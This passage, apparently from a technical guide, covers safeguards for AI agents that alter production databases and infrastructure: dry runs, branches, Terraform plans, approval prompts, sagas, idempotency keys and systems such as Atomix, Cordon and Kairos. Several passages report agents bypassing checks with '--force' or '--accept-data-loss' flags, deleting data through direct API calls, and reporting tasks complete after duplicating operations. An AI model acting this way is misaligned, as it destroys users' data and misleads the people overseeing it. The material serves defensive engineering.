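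A rollback doesn't undo every effect. If a trigger on `orders` calls the delivery company's web service directly, the dry run above sends 48,000 real requests. Because a dry run never commits, it also won't check constraints deferred until commit unless the tool first runs `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE`.

An open transaction also keeps a lock on every row it has changed, so the warehouse program can't update any of those orders until the transaction ends. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, point out that long transactions prevent the database from clearing out old versions of rows. A tool that needs a manager's approval should therefore roll back at once and run the statement again after the manager approves. The second run should have the same row limit, because the data may have changed in between.

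### Databases that cannot roll back schema changes

On some databases, a schema change made as a dry run can't be rolled back. MySQL's manual lists statements, including `ALTER TABLE`, `DROP TABLE` and `TRUNCATE TABLE`, that commit the open transaction before they run. If an agent updates 48,000 orders, alters a table and then rolls back, both changes stay. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* (DDL refers to schema statements) gives an example from an old MySQL version in which even a row inserted after a `CREATE TABLE` survived the rollback, because the transaction had already ended. MariaDB's *SQL statements Causing an Implicit Commit* describes the same behaviour, and according to Oracle's *Types of SQL Statements*, Oracle Database commits both before and after every schema statement.

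| Database | Can a rollback undo a schema change? |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Yes, except creating or dropping a whole database or a tablespace (a storage location) |
| SQL Server | Yes by default, with restrictions under snapshot isolation |
| DB2, Informix, Firebird, Sybase Adaptive Server | Yes |
| MySQL, MariaDB | No |
| Oracle Database | No |

Oracle's *MySQL 9.5 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.5* explains that "atomic DDL" means a single schema statement takes effect completely or not at all, even if the server halts partway. The term is easy to misread because the statement still commits any uncommitted changes made before it.

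PostgreSQL can roll the change back, but most forms of `ALTER TABLE` block even reads of the table until the transaction ends. Previewing a slow schema change on the live database could therefore stop the shop from taking orders.

### Trying a migration on a copy

A safer way to preview a migration is to run it on a copy of the production database. The team then runs the application's tests against the copy, along with the queries that list broken invariants. If the tests pass and the queries return no rows, the team deletes the copy and runs the same migration file on production.

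Copying a large database in full is slow. Newer systems use copy-on-write, in which the copy at first shares all its data with the original, and the system duplicates a piece of data only when one side changes it. PostgreSQL 18 can make such clones, but Ang and colleagues note that the clone must be on the same server, that the server needs a suitable file system such as XFS or Btrfs, and that everyone must disconnect from the source database during cloning. A team could avoid this interruption by cloning a restored backup instead.

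Other products offer branches, which are named copies that an agent can create, change and discard. Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, starts a branch from a chosen point in the database's change log. Dolt stores its tables in a structure similar to that of Git, the version-control system for code. Ang and colleagues found that Dolt was the only production system that fully supported both comparing and merging branches. Comparing branches would let a reviewer see the 48,000 changed dates row by row.

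Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch, but reads in Dolt became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. The benchmark simulates agents that explore many alternatives, in one case with a thousand branches at once, so neither figure should matter much to a company that tests one migration a week. *Git4Data* (2026) is designed for the heavier use. It adds branching, row-level comparison and merging to SQL, and its prototype ran up to ten times as fast as Dolt on the same benchmark.

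Merging suits data that only one process writes. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes Bauplan, a system for analytical data in which every run works on its own branch. All of a run's new tables reach the main data in one step, and only if the run succeeds. The shop's live database keeps receiving orders while the agent works on its branch, so rerunning the tested migration on the live database is usually simpler than merging.

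A copy of the production database mainly lacks traffic. A migration that locks the orders table for five minutes causes no problems on the copy but stops checkout in production, so the team should record how long each lock lasts. A copy may also contain data it shouldn't, including customers' personal data and any keys that triggers use to call outside services. Unless someone replaces those keys first, a test migration can send real messages.

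### Applying exactly the plan that someone reviewed

Infrastructure commands have no transaction to roll back, so Terraform works out their effects in advance. According to *terraform plan command*, by Terraform's maker HashiCorp, Terraform reads the current state of the existing resources, compares it with the written configuration, and lists the actions that would make the resources match it. The list ends with totals, such as 4 to add, 0 to change and 0 to destroy in HashiCorp's sample.

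The plan can go into a file, which a person reads before anything happens:

```sh
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

When given a saved plan file, `terraform apply` performs the operations in that file and doesn't work out new ones. Without the file, a later `terraform apply` may do something different from the plan if the infrastructure has changed. For DataTalks.Club, a saved plan of the destroy command would have listed the course database for deletion.

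The last command also runs without a confirmation prompt. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats a saved plan as approved when it is passed to the command, even if the plan deletes resources. An agent that can run all three commands can therefore approve its own plan. It is safer to give the agent a credential that can only read the infrastructure, and have a separate system apply the saved plans that a person has approved.

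The forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, started by kansberry, explains how Terraform checks that a saved plan is still current. Every new version of Terraform's state file gets a higher number, and the plan records the number of the version it was based on. If the state file has a different number when someone tries to apply the plan, Terraform won't apply it. This check detects when another Terraform run has updated the state file since the plan was made, but not when someone has made a change by hand in the cloud provider's dashboard, because that doesn't update the state file.

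The plan file also contains passwords and other secrets in plain text, even those Terraform hides on screen, so it shouldn't stay in a folder that an agent can read.

### Staging changes as a diff

Some systems collect proposed changes and show them as a diff, a list of differences between the current version and the new one. Railway's dashboard does this for infrastructure. According to Abdelwahab, a user can add a service or remove a database, then discard any of these changes before deploying the rest. This protects only against changes made through the dashboard, and the PocketOS agent bypassed it by sending its deletion straight to the API.

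The shop could do the same for its data. The agent would write to a table of proposals, with the order number, the old date and the new date, and would lose its permission to update `orders`. After a manager has approved a batch, a stored procedure applies it:

```sql
UPDATE orders o SET deliver_by = p.new_date
FROM proposed_dates p
WHERE p.batch = 17 AND o.id = p.order_id
  AND o.deliver_by IS NOT DISTINCT FROM p.old_date;
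```

The last line skips any order whose date has changed since the agent made its proposal. (`IS NOT DISTINCT FROM` works like an equals sign but also treats two missing values as equal.) If the procedure updates fewer rows than the manager approved, it rolls back and the agent has to prepare a new batch. The check detects changes only in the column it compares, so an order that the warehouse has shipped in the meantime would still get a new delivery date unless the procedure also checks the status.

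### Previews of the wrong database

A preview is useful only if it runs against the right database. In a staging database with a single test order, the faulty update changes only one row and stays within the limit. Every preview should therefore show which environment it used. The tool should get this from the open connection, for example by reading the server's address and a one-row table that contains the word "production" or "staging". In a fresh clone of production, that table still contains "production" until someone changes it. The preview also has to use the same account as the real change, because row-level security may hide rows from one account that the other can update.

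### What Prisma changed

A preview also fails if the agent can skip it. Madden (2026) gives Prisma's account of how this happens in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. When a safety check stopped an unattended command, the error message in some schema tools included the flag for bypassing the check, such as `--force` or `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to finish its task would then use the flag. Madden blames this for an incident in which a request about one field led to 87 tables being dropped, in a project whose settings pointed to production.

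When older versions of Prisma couldn't handle a database's state, they suggested running `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes the database. Version 6.5 stopped suggesting resets, and version 6.15 began requiring a person's consent before running the most destructive commands for agents it detected.

Prisma 8 is a larger redesign. It has no reset command, and its error messages end with steps for fixing the actual problem. It plans a migration by comparing two versions of the schema description without connecting to any database, so it has no shadow database, the feature that erased a production database in July 2026. Each operation in a migration is labeled as destructive or not, and has one test that runs before it and another after it.

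For development databases, the command `db update` lists the operations that would destroy data, then stops. The flag `-y` accepts only the listed operations, whereas the older flag `--accept-data-loss` accepted any data loss the command caused. But an agent can add `-y` as easily as it added the older flag.

Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records its schema version, and it won't run a migration if the marker doesn't match the migration's starting version. Staging and production have the same marker when they are at the same version, so the check can't stop a migration meant for one from running on the other. Madden's claim that it stops a migration sent to the wrong connection is therefore too strong.

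An agent with the production password can still bypass all this, so in July 2026 Prisma was planning a service that would keep the password from the agent, test each migration on a copy of production and take a backup before applying it. The post describes one company's changes to its product but gives no figures on whether agents destroy less data with Prisma 8, so it isn't evidence that the redesign works.

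### What an approver needs to see

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts for approving an agent's action in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. Diffs and plans show more, but products mainly use them for file edits and for approving a whole plan. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and linked 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

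*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better information helps people judge an agent's proposed actions. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained raw invoice rows. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt.

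| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the effect could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer forbidden approvals to 3.8 points more. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions.

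Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the user's original instructions, showing the exact action that will run, stating its combined effect and linking that statement to evidence. For a database, the combined effect has to include the size of the change and the chances of reversing it. Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to postpone some deliveries. The approval request could look like this:

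| Item | Example | Where the tool gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | "Postpone Saturday's deliveries from the north warehouse" | The manager's message |
| Target environment | Production | The open connection |
| Row counts | 312 of 48,000 orders, and no rows in other tables | The dry run |
| Irreversible steps | 312 emails to customers | A fixed list of tools with outside effects |
| State of the backup | Taken at 02:00 and stored in a separate account; last test restore yesterday | The backup system |

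Ordinary software should fill in the whole table, because the agent may be wrong, as the Replit agent was about the rollback. If the software can't determine a value, the request should show it as unknown. If the statement or the row count changes after approval, the approval should no longer be valid.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands. The rejections suggest that people do read plans, although many may be about design rather than safety.

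Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told what it was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers were working in a test environment, so they risked less than someone responsible for a live shop would. Anthropic was also arguing for a replacement it had built, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier version of this check did less well on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

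*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Because these figures are self-reported, the real ones are probably worse. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

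Fatigue isn't the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve each action let through about 40% of those seven, although 18 prompts are hardly enough to exhaust anyone. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They saw only 10.9 prompts on average, but about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly said yes when asked. The groups differed in several ways, so the study can't show that fewer prompts made people less careful, but it shows that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to prevent excessive actions.

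### When to require approval

Approval is worth the delay when a mistake would be permanent or when the approver knows something that the software can't check. That covers commands that delete a database or its storage, schema changes that destroy data, and batches of emails or payments. It also covers any change that exceeds its row limit, since the software can't determine whether a change to 48,000 rows is an error or a real price change. If there is no backup, the tool should block a destructive change until one exists, because approval doesn't make the data recoverable.

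Requiring approval only adds delay when the agent is reading data, working on a disposable copy, or making a single-row change that satisfies the constraints and whose old value the shop has saved. If a manager has already approved a $40 refund, a second prompt for permission to call `issue_refund` is unnecessary. If each refund takes six tool calls and every call needs approval, a shop with 100 refunds a day would have to answer 600 prompts. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people needed 33 seconds with the best prompt. At that rate, the shop would spend five and a half hours a day on approvals.

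For longer jobs, approving the whole plan once is better than approving each statement, as long as the tool then runs exactly that plan. A company can also test its approvers, as Anthropic tested its paid testers, by occasionally inserting a dangerous-looking request that does nothing if approved. If approvers accept most of these requests, the company shouldn't count human approval as one of its safeguards.

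## Committing or undoing an agent's actions as a group

A customer has returned a $40 kettle from the $120 order, and a manager has approved the refund. The agent still has to make changes in the shop's database, the payment provider and the email service. A database transaction covers only the database changes, and it shouldn't stay open for the several minutes the job may take. The shop needs another way to ensure that either all of the changes happen or none do.

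### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed the saga for long database transactions that delayed shorter ones. A saga splits a long transaction into steps that commit separately, so other transactions can run between them. The system guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend the steps already taken.

| Step of the refund | Compensation |
|---|---|
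| Record the refund in the shop's database | Mark it as cancelled |
| Ask the provider to return $40 | Charge the customer again, which may need their consent |
| Send the confirmation email | None, though a second email can correct the first |

Only the first compensation works well, so a saga should start with the steps that are easy to undo and end with the payment and the email. If the email then fails, the shop should keep retrying it, because a missing email doesn't justify refunding the payment.

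A saga is not isolated from other transactions between its steps, whatever isolation level each step uses. If the first step records a $40 refund and a later step pays it, a report on the day's refunds run between the two will include $40 that nobody has paid out.

Someone also has to write the compensations. *POLAR* (2026) describes two research systems that automate part of this work. In SagaLLM, a language model works out the compensations while it builds the workflow, and the system calls them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions taken, and a separate undo agent can revert them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on the model to find both the compensating operation and its inputs, since a model can invent either. For a routine job such as a refund, a developer can write the compensations in ordinary code. Each step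 then saves what its compensation will need, such as the provider's reference number for the payment.

Compensations need permissions too. The refund agent's account can call `issue_refund` but can't cancel a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy allowing an action should also allow its compensation. Giving that permission to the program that runs the saga is safer than giving it to the agent.

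Few agent systems can commit or undo actions as a group. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### When the response never arrives

Running a saga requires knowing which steps took effect, but a timeout of a step or its compensation doesn't reveal this. The provider may still be working on the request to return $40. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the available responses: query the service, wait, retry, continue with steps that don't depend on the answer, compensate, or hand the case to a person.

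*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests how well it works to query the provider before retrying, using its own benchmark, LIMBO. The benchmark simulates six services, including billing and email, and causes twelve kinds of fault. A hidden ledger records what happened. The test ran nine models through 25,930 episodes in all.

When an action had succeeded and only the response was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later, the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. Their check found nothing, so they sent a second request, and both went through.

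Li proves that better checking can't solve this. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that always completes the job after a lost request must at some point resend it, so it will also resend a request that is delayed long enough, producing a duplicate. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In a test with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a policy of waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of episodes.

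An agent that retries with the same idempotency key doesn't need to know what happened to the first request. When Li let every write operation in the simulation accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The models attached keys in 98% of episodes without further prompting. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

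The refund tool should therefore create the key itself and save it before it sends anything. The approval's ID is a good basis for the key, since each approval allows only one refund. Including a key on the first request also protects against duplicates when the network delivers a request twice and reports success, a fault that no agent can notice. When most services didn't accept keys, the strongest models produced duplicates in 74% of the episodes with this fault.

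Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an operation. They created duplicates in about 30% of episodes for keyless operations they could look up, but in only 13% when they had no way to check. In the latter case, the strongest models usually asked the simulated human operator, who always knew the correct answer. A real operator may not, but the result is still a reason to give agents someone to ask.

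Keys prevent duplicates only if the service recognises them. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used their own benchmark, *UndoBench*, to test two small Llama models on 12 business workflows in which a response was lost after the action had succeeded. Plain retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Adding a key to every call reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the workflows used a service that recognised keys. Those three had no duplicates.

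Keys may also expire, and Zhu and colleagues treat a retry with an expired key as unsafe. They also compared ways of choosing the next step after a timeout. Two local models safely completed 30 of 58 tasks with advice from a planning program, but only 9 when they saw the same evidence without the advice. But in a separate test without language models, three simpler strategies each completed 28 of 37 tasks, as many as the planner. A shop can probably manage with fixed rules in code that retry with the same key while it is valid, then query the service, then call a person.

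### Workflow engines and restored memories

Durable workflow engines, such as Temporal and AWS Step Functions, handle much of this bookkeeping. They save the result of each finished step and continue from the saved results after a crash. A refund can therefore wait overnight for a manager's approval and resume on another server in the morning. The developer should have the engine save the model's replies too, because the model might choose a different plan if asked again.

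If the engine crashes after an external action, such as a payment, but before saving the result, it will repeat the call. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that a published correctness proof for one such engine, Durable Functions, excludes external calls for this reason. Steps with outside effects still need idempotency keys or a compensating action that is safe to repeat.

Some agent frameworks instead save checkpoints of the agent's memory and return to an earlier one after an error. This doesn't recall an email the agent sent to a customer after that checkpoint, and the restored agent may send it again because it has no record of the first one.

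### Delaying what cannot be undone

The shop can't recall an email, but it can delay one until the database has accepted the refund. With a transactional outbox, `issue_refund` doesn't contact the provider or the email service. It adds two rows to a table in the same transaction that records the refund:

```sql
INSERT INTO outbox (key, action, order_id, amount) VALUES
  ('pay-311',   'return money',      1042, 40),
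  ('email-311', 'send confirmation', 1042, 40);
```

Here 311 is the ID of the approval. If the transaction rolls back, the two rows disappear with the refund. If it commits, a separate program reads them, makes the payment, sends the email, and marks each row as done. If that program crashes after making the payment but before marking its row, it repeats the payment request with the same key. The email service may not accept keys, so the customer might get two confirmations, which does little harm.

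An outbox is enough for an agent whose whole job fits in one procedure. It can't undo an agent's first four calls when the fifth fails, and it doesn't coordinate two agents that work on the same order for several minutes.

### How Atomix settles a group of actions

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, extend the idea of an outbox to all of an agent's tools. Atomix sits between the agents and their tools. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that names the resources a call touches and gives its effect one of three main classes:

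- Reversible effects, such as database writes, happen at once. The adapter supplies a compensation.
- Bufferable effects, such as writes to local files, stay in a private area until the end.
- Irreversible effects, such as emails and money transfers, wait in a queue. The agent receives a reply that confirms only that the call is waiting.

A group of actions then goes through these steps:

1. **Recording.** Atomix gives the transaction a number that marks its place in the order of work. It records every resource the agent reads or changes, along with the version of each resource it read.
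2. **Sealing.** When all the calls have returned, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agents) declares the list of resources and effects complete. If another call arrives for this transaction after that, Atomix aborts it. Without a complete list, Atomix couldn't know which other transactions might conflict with this one.
3. **Waiting for earlier work.** The transaction can commit only when all earlier transactions on every resource it touched have either committed or aborted. Atomix tracks this with a counter for each resource, called a frontier. Transaction *T* may proceed when frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* it touched, where *e*(*T*) is the highest number among its recorded reads and effects.
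4. **Checking for stale reads.** If another transaction has committed a change to something *T* read, Atomix aborts *T* and retries it with the new data. A company can add its own check at this point.
5. **Settling.** On a commit, Atomix applies the buffered changes, sends the queued calls and treats the reversible changes as final. On an abort, it discards what it has held back and runs the compensations in reverse order.

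Suppose the customer asks for the kettle refund twice, once by email and once by chat. Each message goes to a different agent, and a different manager approves each $40 refund. The total is $80, so the shop's $120 limit doesn't stop the second refund.

| Step | Agent A, transaction 1 | Agent B, transaction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads version 7 of the order: no refund | |
| 2 | | Reads version 7 of the order: no refund |
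| 3 | Records a $40 refund; the payment and email wait | |
| 4 | | Records a $40 refund; the payment and email wait |
| 5 | Sealed, with no earlier work to wait for | Sealed, but has to wait for transaction 1 |

If A commits, Atomix sends A's payment and email, and the order moves to version 8. B no longer has to wait, but it had read version 7, so Atomix aborts B. The abort cancels B's refund record and discards its payment and email before anyone outside the shop has seen them. When B retries, it finds the refund for the kettle and stops.

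If A aborts instead, perhaps because one of its calls failed, Atomix cancels A's refund record and discards its payment and email. The order is still at version 7, so what B read is still current and B commits. The customer gets $40 once in either case.

The commit can still stop halfway. Atomix sends queued calls one after another, so the payment may succeed and the email may then fail despite retries. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit, and Atomix reports it to an operator. The shop can't fully prevent it with its own software, because that would require both the payment provider and the email service to support a shared commit procedure.

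### What the Atomix experiments found

For the main test, Mohammadi and colleagues used retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Shunyu Yao and three colleagues published in 2024. Mohammadi's team added the faults and built its own versions of the competing methods. A run counted as a clean success if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or half-undone changes. The team separately tested whether agents sent emails they shouldn't have, in 500 attempts where the surrounding work failed or was cancelled.

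| Method | Clean success, faults in 10% of calls | Clean success, faults in 30% of calls | Invalid sends out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Saga with compensations | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| Reserve, then confirm or cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Lock, log and roll back | 33% | 3% | 0 |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Each success rate comes from 30 tasks, so 57% and 53% are 17 and 16 tasks, a statistical tie. In a longer comparison of 114 runs per method, the two were again statistically tied, at 59% and 54%. Nearly all the methods solved 6 of 10 tasks when there were no faults, which suggests that the model, GPT-4.1, was the main limit on Atomix's score. A newer model would probably allow a higher score.

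Atomix's advantage over the other methods also depends on how the faults arrive. When Mohammadi and colleagues injected faults in bursts, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix solved 20 of 30 tasks and an agent with no protection solved 18. Real services don't normally fail in 30% of calls, and the paper describes that rate as a stress test.

In the email tests, checkpoint replay, which had matched Atomix on the tasks, sent 200 invalid messages because it repeated calls after restoring the agent. Atomix sent none and still delivered all 500 valid messages in a control test. Two older methods also sent no invalid messages once the researchers had connected them to the email tool. One needed about 50 lines of code per tool and the other about 30, compared with 17 for Atomix, so the advantage of Atomix over these two methods for email is that it takes less programming.

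The paper also tested four agents working on the same orders, with some cancelling an order while others changed its address. Without protection, about five conflicts per run got through. Locking each tool call barely helped, because the agent released the lock after reading an order and held none while planning its change. Locking the whole task prevented conflicts but made agents wait even when they were working on different orders. Atomix had no conflicts and didn't make agents wait for others working on different orders.

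A much simpler method, optimistic concurrency control, also let no conflicts through. The agent's update includes the version it read, as in `WHERE id = 1042 AND version = 7`, and fails if the order has changed since. As a result, some work is rejected. In a final test that combined conflicts, emails and a 30% fault rate, the two methods again performed about equally, with 65% clean runs for Atomix and 62% for optimistic control. A company with a few agents should probably start with version checks and an outbox. Atomix is a single-process research prototype, and the paper doesn't claim that it avoids duplicates across several servers.

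### Checking the whole task before release

Atomix can commit a group of actions even when the resulting changes are invalid. In one test it committed all 22 invalid changes, and it blocked them only after the researchers added their own check before the commit. Other systems from 2026 make such a check central to their design. They include *Cordon*; ACID-Agent, built by Sun and colleagues; and Kairos, which Hempel, Loose and colleagues designed to defend against prompt injection (*KAIROS*, 2026).

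| System | Where it intervenes | What it holds back | Main benchmark and who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Tool calls | Irreversible and bufferable effects, until earlier work has finished | τ-bench, by other researchers, with faults added by Atomix's authors |
| Cordon | Tool calls | File changes and outside actions, until the whole task passes a check | 45 risky workflows, by Cordon's authors |
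| ACID-Agent | Each step of a data analysis | Results that haven't passed validation | KramaBench, by other researchers |
| Kairos | The edge of a virtual machine | Effects that its policy can't approve | AgentDojo and two extensions, by other researchers |

Cordon applies an agent's file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent can read but other programs can't. It holds messages and requests to outside services in an outbox. It also records which results the agent derived from which earlier ones. Cordon checks all of this together against the company's policy before either releasing the changes or discarding them.

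Some dangers appear only when an agent's steps are viewed together. An agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise it and post the summary to the team's chat. Each step is routine, but the message may reveal something derived from the key. Or a clean-up command might stay inside the folder the agent is allowed to change, but delete far more files than the policy allows. Cordon has the full list of deletions before any of them is final.

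*Cordon* reports that all 45 risky workflows caused forbidden effects without protection. Cordon stopped all 45, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 too late. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers built the workflows around the kind of danger Cordon is designed to detect, and tested each of the nine categories of defence on only five. Every workflow was also risky, so a system that blocked everything would have stopped all 45 too.

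Results on ordinary tasks suggest that Cordon doesn't just block everything. On parts of τ-bench, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on parts of Terminal-Bench it scored 100% either way. After Cordon rolled back file changes, the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials, compared with 12 when the researchers used Git to reset and clean the folder. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

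The shadow copy covers files and some settings, so Cordon would have to treat a live database as an outside service. Cordon could hold back a `DELETE`, but the agent couldn't then query the result, which it can do inside a database transaction.

### Discarded attempts and held requests

Sun and colleagues' ACID-Agent works in short cycles. In each one, it explores the data without changing anything, runs its analysis code and validates the result. If validation fails, the system removes the attempt from both the workspace and the agent's memory, then tries again. As part of validation, a small language model estimates how well the evidence supports the agent's decisions.

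The system scored 74.6 on KramaBench's 104 data-analysis tasks, while Claude Code scored 64.0 with the same Qwen model. With GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4 and 74.2. Removing failed attempts seems to matter, since the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when they stayed in the workspace and memory. But the experiments involve no payments, emails or live records, so they don't test whether the system can undo outside effects. The system's name also implies a stronger guarantee than it provides, because validation by a model can't guarantee consistency the way a declared constraint does.

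Kairos runs an unmodified agent inside a virtual machine. Everything the agent writes to its working folder or sends over the network crosses the machine's boundary, whether it comes from a listed tool or a script the agent just wrote. A policy approves any of these effects whose important values, such as a recipient's address, come from trusted sources. Kairos holds the rest while the agent continues with a copy of its files and stand-in replies to its requests. A separate language model later decides whether to release the held effects, using the agent's subsequent actions as evidence. If the agent needs a real reply, as when it fetches a web page, the model has to decide before the request is sent.

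On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as without protection. When Hempel and colleagues had Kairos refuse every doubtful effect immediately instead of holding it and deciding later, the agent completed only 42.7%.

These tests passed simulated tool calls to Kairos through an adapter, so they measured its decisions but not its ability to catch effects at the boundary. They also addressed attacks rather than mistakes. A careless refund for the wrong order may contain only trusted values, in which case the policy would approve it.

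Holding effects lowers agents' success rate when later steps depend on them. On open-ended tasks under attack, agents kept 90% of their usual success rate after one held effect, but 62% after two or more. Kairos also can't roll back the agent's memory. If it blocks an email, it has to notify the agent, which might otherwise tell the customer that the email is on its way.

### Where the protection breaks down

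Atomix and Cordon protect only against calls that pass through them. They would not have detected the PocketOS agent's deletion request, which went straight to Railway's API. Kairos would have detected it, but would also have needed a reason to hold it. An operator using Atomix or Cordon should give the service credentials only to the runtime and block the agent's direct network access.

Errors in the adapters are harder to spot. If the adapter for `cancel_order` treats the call as a reversible database write, any email the tool sends goes out immediately. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, Atomix let through 300 of 500 invalid messages. In another test, they listed too few resources for each call, and 66 of 200 runs broke an invariant. This can happen if one adapter refers to "order 1042" and another to "all orders of customer 88", and nobody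 has specified that the two overlap. Listing too many resources is safer because it only makes agents wait.

In the Atomix tests, 35 of 200 runs without compensations left damage behind. But compensations can also fail. In another test with deliberately injected compensation failures, 43 of 600 transactions ended with changes that Atomix couldn't undo. It correctly flagged all 43, but a person still had to repair them.

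Later changes can make a compensation impossible. Suppose a saga corrects an order's payment from $120 to $150, and another agent then refunds $140. If the saga fails and tries to restore the payment to $120, the database rejects the change because refunds may not exceed the payment. The shop would first have to deal with the second agent's refund.

Finally, other people and programs can see a reversible change before the system reverses it. If an agent marks an unpaid order as paid and Atomix restores the old status a minute later, the warehouse may already have packed the parcel. Atomix keeps its own transactions from committing on outdated data, but it doesn't control the warehouse program. The shop can avoid the problem by treating any change that triggers work elsewhere as irreversible, so Atomix holds it until the commit. The agent could also use an intermediate status that the warehouse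 ignores, such as "payment under review".

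## Checking an agent's plan before it runs

Atomix and Cordon check an agent's actions after the agent has requested them. In a plan check, the agent writes down its intended steps, and a program examines every path through them before the first tool call. Researchers have built such programs for business processes since the 1990s. These programs can also check an agent's plan if it exists as a graph of steps before it runs, but they can't determine whether a refund is correct unless someone has written down what makes a refund correct.

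### Workflow nets and soundness

The usual method, which van der Aalst introduced in *Verification of Workflow Nets*, represents a business process as a Petri net, a diagram of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. A transition can fire when every place that leads into it has a token. When it fires, it takes one token from each of those places and puts one in each place it leads to.

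A workflow net is a Petri net for a single case, such as one refund request. Van der Aalst, in *Workflow Verification*, requires it to have one start, one end, and nothing that lies off the paths between them. Each transition is a step in the process. Here is a small net for the returned kettle:

| Step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | start | refund due, kettle received |
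| Reject | start | end |
| Return the money | refund due | money returned |
| Restock the kettle | kettle received | kettle restocked |
| Close the case | money returned, kettle restocked | end |

A case begins with one token in "start", so a manager can either approve or reject it. After an approval, the shop can return the money and restock the kettle in either order, but it can't close the case until it has done both.

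This net is sound. *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, defines soundness by three requirements, and a small mistake can break any of them.

| Requirement | Exact meaning | A mistake that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Every case can finish | From any state the case can reach, it can still reach the state with one token in "end" and none elsewhere | "Reject" puts its token in "money returned", so a rejected case waits for a kettle that nobody will restock |
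| Every case finishes cleanly | When "end" has a token, no other place has one | "Close the case" needs only "money returned", so a case can end before anyone restocks the kettle |
| No step is dead | Every step can happen in at least one run | A new step needs tokens from both "Approve" and "Reject", but each case gets only one of the two |

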